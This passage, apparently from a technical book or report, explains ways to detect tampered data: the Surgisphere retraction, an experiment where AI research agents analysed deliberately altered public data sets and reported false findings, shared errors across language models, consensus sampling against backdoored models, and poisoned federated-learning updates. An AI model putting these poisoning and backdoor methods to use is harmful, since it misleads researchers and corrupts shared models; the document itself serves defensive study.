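Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2026), in *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?*, used a cutoff of 3 for this kind of score to flag only truly unusual results. In 358 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one question, they compared keeping every result with four common ways of removing or trimming the unusual ones. The pooled estimates barely changed, but in 11.5% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the four methods changed whether the result was statistically significant. Nearly all of these results had been close to the significance threshold.

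Deleting every data set that fails the test is therefore risky. Havranek and colleagues stress that no statistical diagnostic can show which results are the "true" outliers. An odd set may be the only one that nobody tampered with, or it may come from the only network that treats children. Finding out why a set is odd requires evidence from outside the comparison. An analyst who picks the deletion rule after seeing the results can also push a borderline finding either way, which is one reason to fix the rule in advance.

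### Surgisphere

In 2020, researchers used such evidence to expose a data set that had already influenced medical policy around the world. On 22 May, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study reporting that hospital patients with COVID-19 who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a US company whose chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. According to Offord, in *Disputed Hydroxychloroquine Study Brings Scrutiny to Surgisphere*, the database supposedly covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, and only Surgisphere had access to it. In response to the study, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial, and regulators in Britain and France also took action.

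The Australian data had one of the clearest problems. Surgisphere reported 73 deaths at five Australian hospitals by 21 April. *Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine trial*, an article from Australia's college of general practitioners (RACGP), notes that Johns Hopkins University had counted only 67 deaths in the whole country by that date.

The between-set test would not have flagged this. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so if 73 and 67 were independent counts of the same thing, *z* would be 6/√(73 + 67), or about 0.5. But five hospitals cannot have more deaths than the country they are in. Official counts can lag by a few days, which might explain six missing deaths but not why five hospitals had practically all of Australia's deaths. Comparing a part with its whole can therefore expose false data even when the numbers are close.

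RACGP credits the *Guardian* with finding the discrepancy. The statistician James Watson recalls, in an interview in Menzies' *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, that a reader pointed it out in comments on the blog of a fellow statistician, Andrew Gelman. Watson and his colleagues then contacted Joshua Davis, the head of Australia's infectious disease society, who asked the big hospitals whether they had supplied the data. None had heard of Surgisphere.

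Surgisphere said that it had wrongly classified one Asian hospital as Australian, and corrected the figures. The *Guardian* then contacted five hospitals in Melbourne and two in Sydney, whose cooperation Surgisphere would have needed to reach even the corrected number of patients. All seven denied any role. The statistics blog StatsChat (2020) concluded that the Australian data "are impossible again", and noted that Australian patients made up less than one in a thousand of the claimed database. The checkers found the problem in this small part of the data because good independent records existed for it.

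Watson, Adler and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison for Africa in their open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity*. For the data to be accurate, hospitals linked to Surgisphere would have had to treat nearly 25% of the continent's COVID-19 cases and record 40% of its deaths, all with sophisticated electronic monitoring. The researchers also objected that patients and treatments varied unusually little between continents, a sign of the excessive regularity that checkers look for within a single data set. They asked Surgisphere for the data's provenance, including totals for each hospital and the agreements under which hospitals had shared their data. The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) reports that 146 researchers raised these concerns.

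Surgisphere never provided the records. Three of the study's authors arranged an independent review, but the company refused to transfer the full data set or its client contracts, citing confidentiality (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*). The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the study on 5 June, two weeks after publication, saying they could no longer vouch for the data.

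The comparisons had shown that some of the figures could not be right, but not how they arose or whether anyone had intended to deceive. The comparisons also did not show that the drug worked. *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts that on the day of the retraction, the investigators of RECOVERY, a separate trial, stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine because it had not reduced deaths. A finding that rests on false data may be wrong in either direction or happen to be right.

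### Copies of one source

Other findings also came from the Surgisphere database. Retraction Watch's *A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial* (2020) reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted an article that used the same database, and that *The Lancet* retracted a commentary on the hydroxychloroquine study. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes a third paper based on the database, from April 2020, which reported a death rate of 0.7% among patients who took the drug ivermectin and 18.6% among those who did not. These publications could not confirm one another, since they would all be wrong if the database was. But a reader in May 2020 who saw Surgisphere's data in two leading journals and a much-discussed preprint could reasonably have thought it well established.

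Altman and Bland say their test applies only to independent estimates, which rules out comparing a group with part of itself or comparing two estimates from the same patients. Public data sets can easily fail this requirement, because researchers download, merge and republish one another's data under new names.

Ignoring the rule can make the test flag unaltered data. Suppose someone raises the side-effect rate in one network's data from 10% to 12%, and seven websites republish the altered version. The checker now has eight data sets showing 12% and one unaltered set showing 10%. If the checker treats the eight as independent sources, the unaltered set has a *z* of −6.3 and looks tampered with. If the checker knows the eight are copies and counts them once, *z* is −2/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or −4.7. The disagreement is still real, but it is between two sources, and the test cannot show which is wrong.

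Partial copying can also hide a disagreement. If a comparison set took half of its 10,000 records from the altered data, it would show a rate of about 11%, and the gap between the two sets would shrink from 2 points to 1.

Data sets can share errors without sharing any records, for instance when several hospitals use the same faulty laboratory test. If the errors of *k* data sets have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

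*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sets. With exact copies, *ρ* is 1 and the formula gives 1, however many copies there are. Eight data sets with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. In practice the checker seldom knows *ρ*, so this is mainly a warning against counting data sets.

Matching values can reveal copying, but they can also have innocent causes. Havranek and colleagues found 664 surplus rows in their collection that repeated both the estimate and the standard error of another row in the same meta-analysis. They traced the matching rows in the exercise studies to their sources and found separate results that coincided after rounding. They could not trace the matches in psychology, because that collection did not record which study each number came from. They had also planned to merge estimates from the same study before repeating the analysis, but only the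 psychotherapy data had the necessary labels. Without a record of where each number came from, a checker cannot tell whether several rows come from different sources or from the same one.

### Research agents and altered copies

AI agents increasingly find and analyse data for researchers, so they have to decide which data sets to trust. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested how well agents do this when one of the available data sets is an altered copy of a genuine one.

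They imagine an outsider who wants to create a false scientific controversy. This person downloads a public data set, changes it to favour a chosen conclusion and uploads the new version to a public repository under a different account. A scientist then asks an AI agent to research the subject, and the agent finds the altered version, analyses it and reports the false conclusion. The scientist is honest, nobody has tampered with the agent's model, and the outsider never sees the scientist's instructions. If several scientists publish the result, the outsider can cite their papers as independent confirmation, although they all rely on the same altered file.

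The experiment covered five topics:

- discrimination in hiring
- immigration and fertility rates in Europe
- the race of drivers whom police stop in Philadelphia
- the safety of self-driving cars compared with human drivers in California
- the effect of using generative AI on people's motivation for later tasks

For each topic, the researchers made two altered versions of a genuine data set, one that contradicted the finding the genuine data supported and one that exaggerated it. Depending on the topic, they changed values, added invented records or invented a companion data set, and they always included misleading documentation. Only one version was available at a time. The researchers kept the altered files in private repositories that looked public to the agents, so that nobody else would download them.

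The researchers tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent received three kinds of prompt, ranging from a single neutral sentence to detailed instructions for a critical analysis. No prompt mentioned a particular data set, and one person wrote the prompts while another altered the data. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs. Another AI model scored the results, and its scores agreed well with those of a human who checked 45 of the runs.

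The agents retrieved the altered data in 84% of runs. In 50% of runs, their final report presented false findings without a caveat, and in another 10% it presented them with a caveat or some sign of suspicion. Whether the altered data contradicted or exaggerated the genuine finding made no measurable difference, which suggests that an attacker could choose the conclusion. Gemini was fully deceived in 62% of its runs, Claude in 55% and Codex in 31%.

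The agents flagged a problem with the altered data in only 6% of runs, or 27 out of 450. In 23 of those, they blamed an honest mistake, such as poor methodology. They recognised deliberate manipulation in just four.

When the prompt asked for a more critical analysis, agents reached fewer false conclusions. The share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61% with the shortest prompt to 27% with the most critical one, but the detection rate showed no reliable trend. Gyevnár and colleagues emphasise that agents with critical prompts were less likely to retrieve the altered data. This is only part of the explanation, because retrieval fell by 14 percentage points and false conclusions by almost 35. Some agents retrieved the data and noticed nothing wrong with it, but avoided the false conclusion because they set the data aside for other reasons, for example because it had not been peer reviewed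 or did not suit the method in the prompt.

Some agents retrieved both the genuine data and the altered copy, but doubted the genuine data because they believed the false documentation's claim that the original study had methodological flaws. One agent stated that the altered data came from a pre-registered study, one whose plan was published in advance, although even the false documentation did not claim this. Another stated that a peer-reviewed paper about the genuine data also cited the altered version. Gyevnár and colleagues do not report how often agents doubted the genuine data, but these cases show that having two data sets on the same question does little good if an agent judges one by what the other's documentation says about it.

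Comparing the copy with its original could also have missed the tampering. The genuine hiring data ended in 2021 and the genuine traffic data in mid-2018, and the researchers added invented records for later years. An agent that compared only the years present in both versions could have found a perfect match and concluded that the copy was genuine. To check the invented records, it would have needed data that someone else had collected for the same period.

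### A provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences that anyone can add to an agent's instructions. One was a "scientist persona", a system prompt that describes an honest, rigorous and critical researcher. The other combined this persona with an audit of each data set, in which the agent carries out five checks and merges the results into a risk rating:

- whether credible publications use the data set
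- whether downloads, stars and similar signs of use suggest that people trust it
- whether simple statistics, such as the range and average, reveal anomalies
- whether it is consistent with other data sets on the same or a closely related topic
- whether someone might have manipulated it to distort results

They ran another 450 trials, 150 for each defence and 150 with neither, all with the shortest prompt.

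| Condition | Agent used the altered data | Report contained false findings, with or without caveats | Agent flagged the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86% | 77% | 8% |
| Scientist persona | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Persona and audit | 40% | 9% | 77% |

With the persona alone, 17% of the runs still ended with false findings and no caveat, compared with none of the 150 runs with the audit. The agents failed to flag the altered data in 34 of the audited runs, but in those runs the false findings either did not reach the report or came with a caveat. Zero failures in 150 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The audit also made the agents more likely to suspect deliberate manipulation rather than a mistake. They identified manipulation in 59% of runs, compared with 14% for the persona alone.

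Of the five checks, consistency with other data sets was the best predictor of a high risk rating. A worse score on this check multiplied the odds of a high rating by about 648. An increase that large would turn a 1% chance into an 87% chance. The multiplier was about 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for publications and 30 for signs of popularity.

These figures support comparing data sets, but less strongly than their size suggests. The agent produced the final rating by combining its own scores on the five checks, so the analysis shows which checks influenced that rating most, not how much tampering each would catch alone. Such large ratios from only 150 runs are also likely to be imprecise. Researchers would have to run the audit with and without the comparison to find out how much it contributes.

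Gyevnár and colleagues did count false alarms on genuine data, but only as a by-product. In three cases, the audit advised against using a genuine data set because it contained real statistical oddities. They report a false alarm rate of 2.0%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5.7%. If one data set in a hundred had been tampered with, a detection rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 2% would mean that about 28% of the audit's warnings were correct.

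The three agents often missed different cases. Across all 450 runs in this second set, Claude recognised manipulation in 63% of its runs on AI and motivation but only 30% of those on hiring, while Codex did best on hiring, at 57%. Counting a case as flagged if at least one agent flagged it raised the detection rate from 31% to 72% with the persona and from 77% to 96% with the audit. If the agents' misses were completely independent, the combined rates would be about 67% and 99%, so the misses were close to independent in this experiment. Combining warnings this way would also combine the agents' false alarms.

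All five topics were social or technological questions on which experts disagree, and all the data came in tables. Agents might resist false data better in medicine or physics, where they have firmer expectations of the right answer. But Gyevnár and colleagues think altered data might be harder to detect in specialised fields, because even understanding the question takes expertise.

The researchers used the same altered data sets with and without the audit. A real attacker could revise the data sets to pass the five checks, but the experiment did not test this. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that most of the repositories they used count downloads by a data set's own uploader, and that fake accounts can make a data set look more popular.

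The comparison with other data sets is harder to defeat, but an attacker could upload several altered sets that agree with one another. In the study by Gyevnár and colleagues, only one altered version was online at a time, so the attacker had not planted any of the other data sets the agents found on the topic. They mention that more advanced attackers might launch several attacks in parallel, but they did not study this. An agent that found three planted data sets and one genuine one might judge the genuine one to be inconsistent, unless it could establish who had collected each set.

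## Comparing answers from independent models

The pharmacist can seldom find out whose data influenced a chatbot's answer, but can ask several chatbots the same question and compare their answers. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. Suppose three models each say whether a dose is safe, and tampering misleads each model on 10% of questions. If the tampering affects each model independently, the probability that it misleads exactly two of them is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the probability that it misleads all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The majority is then wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single model. With five models, the figure would be 0.9%.

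If all three models rely on the same tampered source, it misleads all of them at once, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. The error rate is the same if only two models share the source, because they always outvote the third. The third model would usually disagree, though, so someone who compared the individual answers could still notice a problem.

Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it a false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. Its probability is

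FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Two independent models that each accept 10% of false claims will both accept the same one 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 3.7%.

The error rate of a three-model majority also depends on how often all three models fail together, which can't be determined from the correlation between pairs. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, uses a simple model of correlated voters in which a correlation of 0.3 would raise the majority's error rate from 2.8% to about 7%.

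### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. The method assumes that programs written independently also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

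In one experiment, 27 students at two US universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases and then ran on one million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

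About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same ones. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one application, and that voting might still make software more reliable, though by less than the theory predicted. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

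Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake concerned the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different tools did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

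Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. But more than half of the 387 came from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, and any two good programs outvote it. Almost every group that still failed did so on about 419 inputs, roughly as many as a typical faulty program on its own. Voting therefore removed faults unique to one program very well but did almost nothing about shared faults. If an attacker alters only one model, that model resembles the one bad program, which is encouraging for detection.

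### How often language models make the same mistake

If two models are both wrong but give different answers, a comparison reveals that something is amiss. It misses only identical wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. These comparisons probably overstate how much the models have in common, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But the team also found correlated errors in a different kind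 of task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions across 1,800 pairs.

On both leaderboards, when two models got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

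Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They had to correct for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

*κ* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

where *c*obs is the observed agreement and *c*exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Take two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or 81.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, *κ* is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

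The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The average *κ* rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that models share errors, but the amount varies enormously:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters.
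- In *Unanimously Bullish*, the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on share prices had a correlation of 0.96. By the formula for copied data sets, the three models were worth 1.03 independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, when independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.
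- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is the main exception. Across 62 tasks, the weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of the two best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12.

Forecasts exaggerate the problem somewhat, since every forecaster will be wrong about an event that nobody could foresee. Still, Claude and Gemini had an error correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study and 0.12 in the last one. The model versions may have differed, and 62 tasks is a small sample, but a gap that wide suggests that the degree of independence between two brands isn't fixed. A hospital that wants to cross-check doses would have to measure the correlation on questions about doses.

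Choosing models from different families is a common precaution, which Gorbett and colleagues tested on 15 models from five families. For this test, they read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. This is because false agreement also depends on each model's own error rate, so adding an unusual but inaccurate model can do more harm than good.

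### Adding more voters

If three models are too alike, a user might try thirty. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show why this has limited value. Their theory treats each model's tendency to err as the sum of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. A large vote averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared one. For models of accuracy *p*, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

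Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *ρ* is the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. With *p* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.6, the error rate never falls below about 4.9%, however many models vote.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of task, such as checking facts and reviewing code, and found an average correlation of about 0.6 between downloadable models from different families. Asking one model the same question repeatedly was almost useless, with a median correlation of 1.00. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling the same model to use a different strategy on each attempt did not work either.

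Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs would predict. No vote among these models could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems, since a vote can only choose an answer that some model gives. With only 17 such problems, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

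When several of the models voting on an answer belong to one family, they can outvote the rest. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes combining each family's answers into a single vote. This would stop five versions of one company's model from outvoting two unrelated ones, provided the user knows which models are related.

A majority is also not always the right threshold. If three independent models each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous doses, requiring all three to approve reduces that to 0.1%. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of safe doses, this rule rejects 27% of them. Li and Hai chose thresholds according to the loss from each kind of mistake, which reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Taking the correlations into account reduced it by another 3%.

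These figures describe ordinary errors, because none of the studies tampered with a model. Two models that share most of their ordinary errors can still be tampered with separately, for example when an employee of one provider edits its system prompt. Models with very different errors may still retrieve the same doctored web page. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote stays correct if most of the models in it give the same correct answer despite a change to the input. A trigger that works on only one of three models would therefore fail to change the result. Tampering can even be easier to detect among similar models, since an altered answer stands out more when untampered models nearly always agree.

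### Consensus sampling

Voting works for short answers such as "safe" or "unsafe" but not for a page of advice or a computer program, because two honest models almost never write the same long text. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes checking how likely the other models were to give an answer, rather than whether they gave it. A language model can calculate this likelihood for any text by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens.

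The algorithm takes *k* models, a number *s* of models that the user assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. The user does not have to know which models are safe or be able to recognise an unsafe answer. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it write a candidate answer *y*.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to *y*, and sort these from lowest to highest.
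3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*. The result is the acceptance ratio, which is never more than 1.
4. Release *y* with a probability equal to the acceptance ratio. Otherwise, discard it and start another round.
5. If *R* rounds pass without a release, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose there are three models, *s* is 2, and the possible answers are A, B and X. The first two models are honest and never give X, while an attacker has altered the third to give X 80% of the time.

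| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of two lowest | Acceptance ratio | Released in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 30% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A user who picked a model at random would get X 27% of the time. The algorithm draws X just as often but never releases it, because the two lowest probabilities that the models assign to X are both zero. In one round, the algorithm releases A or B 55% of the time and abstains 45% of the time. The chance that it abstains in five rounds in a row is 0.45⁵, or about 2%.

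Kalai and colleagues proved that the algorithm's probability of giving an unsafe answer is always at most *R* times the average probability for the *s* safest models. The last column of the table shows why. In one round, the chance of releasing a particular answer equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average that the *s* safest models assign to it. Summing over all unsafe answers shows that the chance of releasing one in a single round is at most the safest models' average probability of giving one, and *R* rounds multiply this limit by at most *R*.

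If the two safest models each have a one-in-a-million chance of recommending a lethal dose, the total chance over five rounds stays below five in a million, whatever the third model does. The guarantee is much less useful against everyday mistakes, because if even the safest models are wrong 10% of the time, the limit over five rounds is 50%. The method is better suited to preventing harmful answers that an honest model would hardly ever give.

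Hiding a backdoor so well that no practical examination of the model could find it also gives an attacker no special advantage, because the algorithm doesn't search for backdoors. Kalai and colleagues point out that the attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models, which in this example means at least two of the three.

If the attacker manages that, the method can do worse than picking a model at random. Suppose model 2 has the same altered probabilities as model 3, (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The two lowest probabilities for X are then 0 and 0.8, so the algorithm releases X in 40% of rounds, and A and B in only 10% each. Two-thirds of the answers it releases are X, compared with 53% for a model picked at random. Setting *s* to 1 would block X again, because model 1 still assigns it zero probability, but the algorithm would then abstain a third of the time even after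 five rounds. With *s* = 1, a single hostile model can also force the algorithm to abstain every time by assigning zero probability to everything the other models produce.

### Experiments and costs

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments. The first used three sources of random strings of 64 zeros and ones in place of AI models. Two sources were safe, and the third hid a secret of 1 to 16 digits in its strings. The algorithm suppressed long secrets more strongly than short ones, as the theory predicts, because a safe source will often produce a one-digit secret by accident but hardly ever a long one.

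The second experiment used an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources generated ordinary pictures. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its pictures, which looked no different. Picking a source at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 attempts at any setting. It abstained 37% of the time with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

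This was an easy test, which the researchers call a sanity check. The hostile source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and everything else 0, and did not try to imitate the other sources. The two honest sources were the same model, so they gave each picture the same probability. Zero releases in 30 attempts is compatible with a true release rate of up to 12%.

Two different honest models agree much less, and this is the method's greatest practical weakness. Suppose one model writes a 200-word answer, and a second would have given each word 5% less probability. The second model's probability for the whole answer is then 0.95²⁰⁰ times the first's, or about 0.0035% of it. If no two honest models overlap by more than that, the algorithm will nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that honest language models may have very little overlap, even when trained the same way. They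 add that a good model adapts to the style of the preceding text, so the probabilities may not fall so fast.

Short answers in a fixed format overlap far more. If the pharmacist asks for only a whole number of milligrams, honest models can easily give the same text. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models write short hints, which a small model that is unlikely to hide anything then uses to write the final text. They also describe a version that multiplies the acceptance ratio by 2*ᴸ*, capped at 1. It abstains less, but the limit on its risk is 2*ᴸ* times as high.

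Independence conflicts with overlap. Models that different groups train in different ways are less likely to share an attacker's changes, but they are also less likely to assign high probability to one another's wording. The algorithm also needs the probability that every model gives to every candidate. Few users of a commercial chatbot can obtain these probabilities, and a dishonest provider could report false ones. The guarantee covers one question at a time, so the small risk on each question adds up for a pharmacy that asks thousands.

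### Reliable Consensus Sampling

A service that often refuses to answer will soon lose its users. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling that never abstains. The variant runs the same rounds but keeps each rejected candidate and its acceptance ratio. If all *R* rounds fail, it takes up to *s* candidates with the highest ratios. For each, it adds up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it releases the candidate with the largest sum.

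In the example with A, B and X, the variant can release X, which the original algorithm would never do. With only one round, the variant has to release whatever the model wrote, so X appears 27% of the time, the same as for a random choice of model. With five rounds, X appears up to about 1% of the time.

The variant's guarantee has an extra term equal to the probability that all *R* rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. This term shrinks quickly when honest models overlap. When they hardly overlap, the variant gives the fallback answer in nearly every case, where the original would abstain, and its guarantee offers almost no assurance.

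The paper reports that the variant raised the "safe rate", the share of all questions that end with an answer from a safe model, about fivefold. Abstentions lower this rate just as answers from unsafe models do, and counting the two separately gives a different result.

| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Original | 20% | 8% | 72% |
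| A minority | Reliable | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Colluding | Original | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Colluding | Reliable | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The variant about doubled the share of questions answered by an unsafe model, but a larger proportion of the answers it released came from safe models (83% compared with 72% in the first case, and 68% compared with 9% under collusion). Which method is better depends on what happens after an abstention. A pharmacist can look the dose up in a reference book, so the original seems preferable there. An automated system that must act on some answer might do better with the variant. The experiments simulated unsafe models by distorting the probabilities of safe ones, so neither method has yet been tested on a language model that someone had actually tampered with.

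### Interpreting a disagreement

In the example, the algorithm blocks X because only model 3 assigns it a high probability. It would also block X if X were the correct dose after a recent safety warning and only model 3 had been trained since, because the numbers would be the same. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation, reasoning that a "lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one".

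A model that disagrees with the majority is often right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did so on only 84.3%. On about one question in seven, then, at least one model was right when the majority was not, and an auditor who treated dissent as a sign of tampering would have flagged a correct answer.

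When models disagree, often nobody has altered any of them. Two unaltered models that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently, will disagree on 18% of them. If an attacker makes one of them give a false answer to one more question in every thousand, the rate of disagreement rises to 18.08%. Even a checker who knew the normal rate exactly would need nearly 900,000 questions before that increase reached the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The task is much easier if the checker already suspects tampering on a particular topic, such as one drug, and asks only about that.

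A model that does not contradict itself may still have been tampered with. Gorbett and colleagues developed a check that does not require knowing the correct answers. Each model judges two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot expose models that accept the false claim and reject the true one. Models successfully altered to call a dangerous dose safe would pass, because they would also deny that it was dangerous.

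Later information can help identify the altered model. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* adds a feedback step. If someone discovers that a released answer was unsafe, the model that gave it the highest probability is no longer used for similar questions. In simulations, about 90% of the models this step singled out were unsafe. But the step starts only after a harmful answer has reached a user and someone has recognised it as harmful.

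The direction of the disagreements is also informative. Suppose two models disagree on 50 questions about which of two brands of a drug is better. If neither model leans towards a brand, each should favour the first brand in about 25 of them. If one model favours it in 40, that is 4.2 standard errors more than expected, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The comparison doesn't show whether this model leans towards the first brand or the other model leans towards the second. Clinical trials of the two drugs might settle that, but one-sided training data could produce the same lean without any tampering.

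## Joint training with participants who may cheat

Organisations that train a model together can look for tampering during training by comparing what each of them contributes, whereas comparing the answers of finished models can reveal it only afterwards.

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that predicts a drug's side effects. None of them has enough patients, and privacy rules prevent them from pooling their records. Federated learning lets them train a model together while the records stay in each hospital. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it a little further on its own records and returns an update, a list of numbers showing how much each weight changed. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and sends out the new version. This process often repeats for thousands of rounds.

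The usual way to combine updates is a weighted average. If participant *i* holds *n*ᵢ of the *N* records and sends the update *g*ᵢ, the server changes the weights in proportion to

*g* = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) *g*ᵢ

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists some early users of joint training. Google used it to train the word suggestions on its Android keyboard, the Chinese bank WeBank used it to predict credit risk, and more than ten drug companies used it to search for new drugs.

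A participant can cheat by training on falsified records or by making up the update. The server cannot check the records because it never receives them. The false update then changes the model that all ten hospitals will use. The participant may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single dishonest participant can move any weighted average of the participants' updates to any value. For example, if four honest hospitals propose to change a model weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth sends −9, the average is −1.0 and the weight moves in the wrong direction.

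### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

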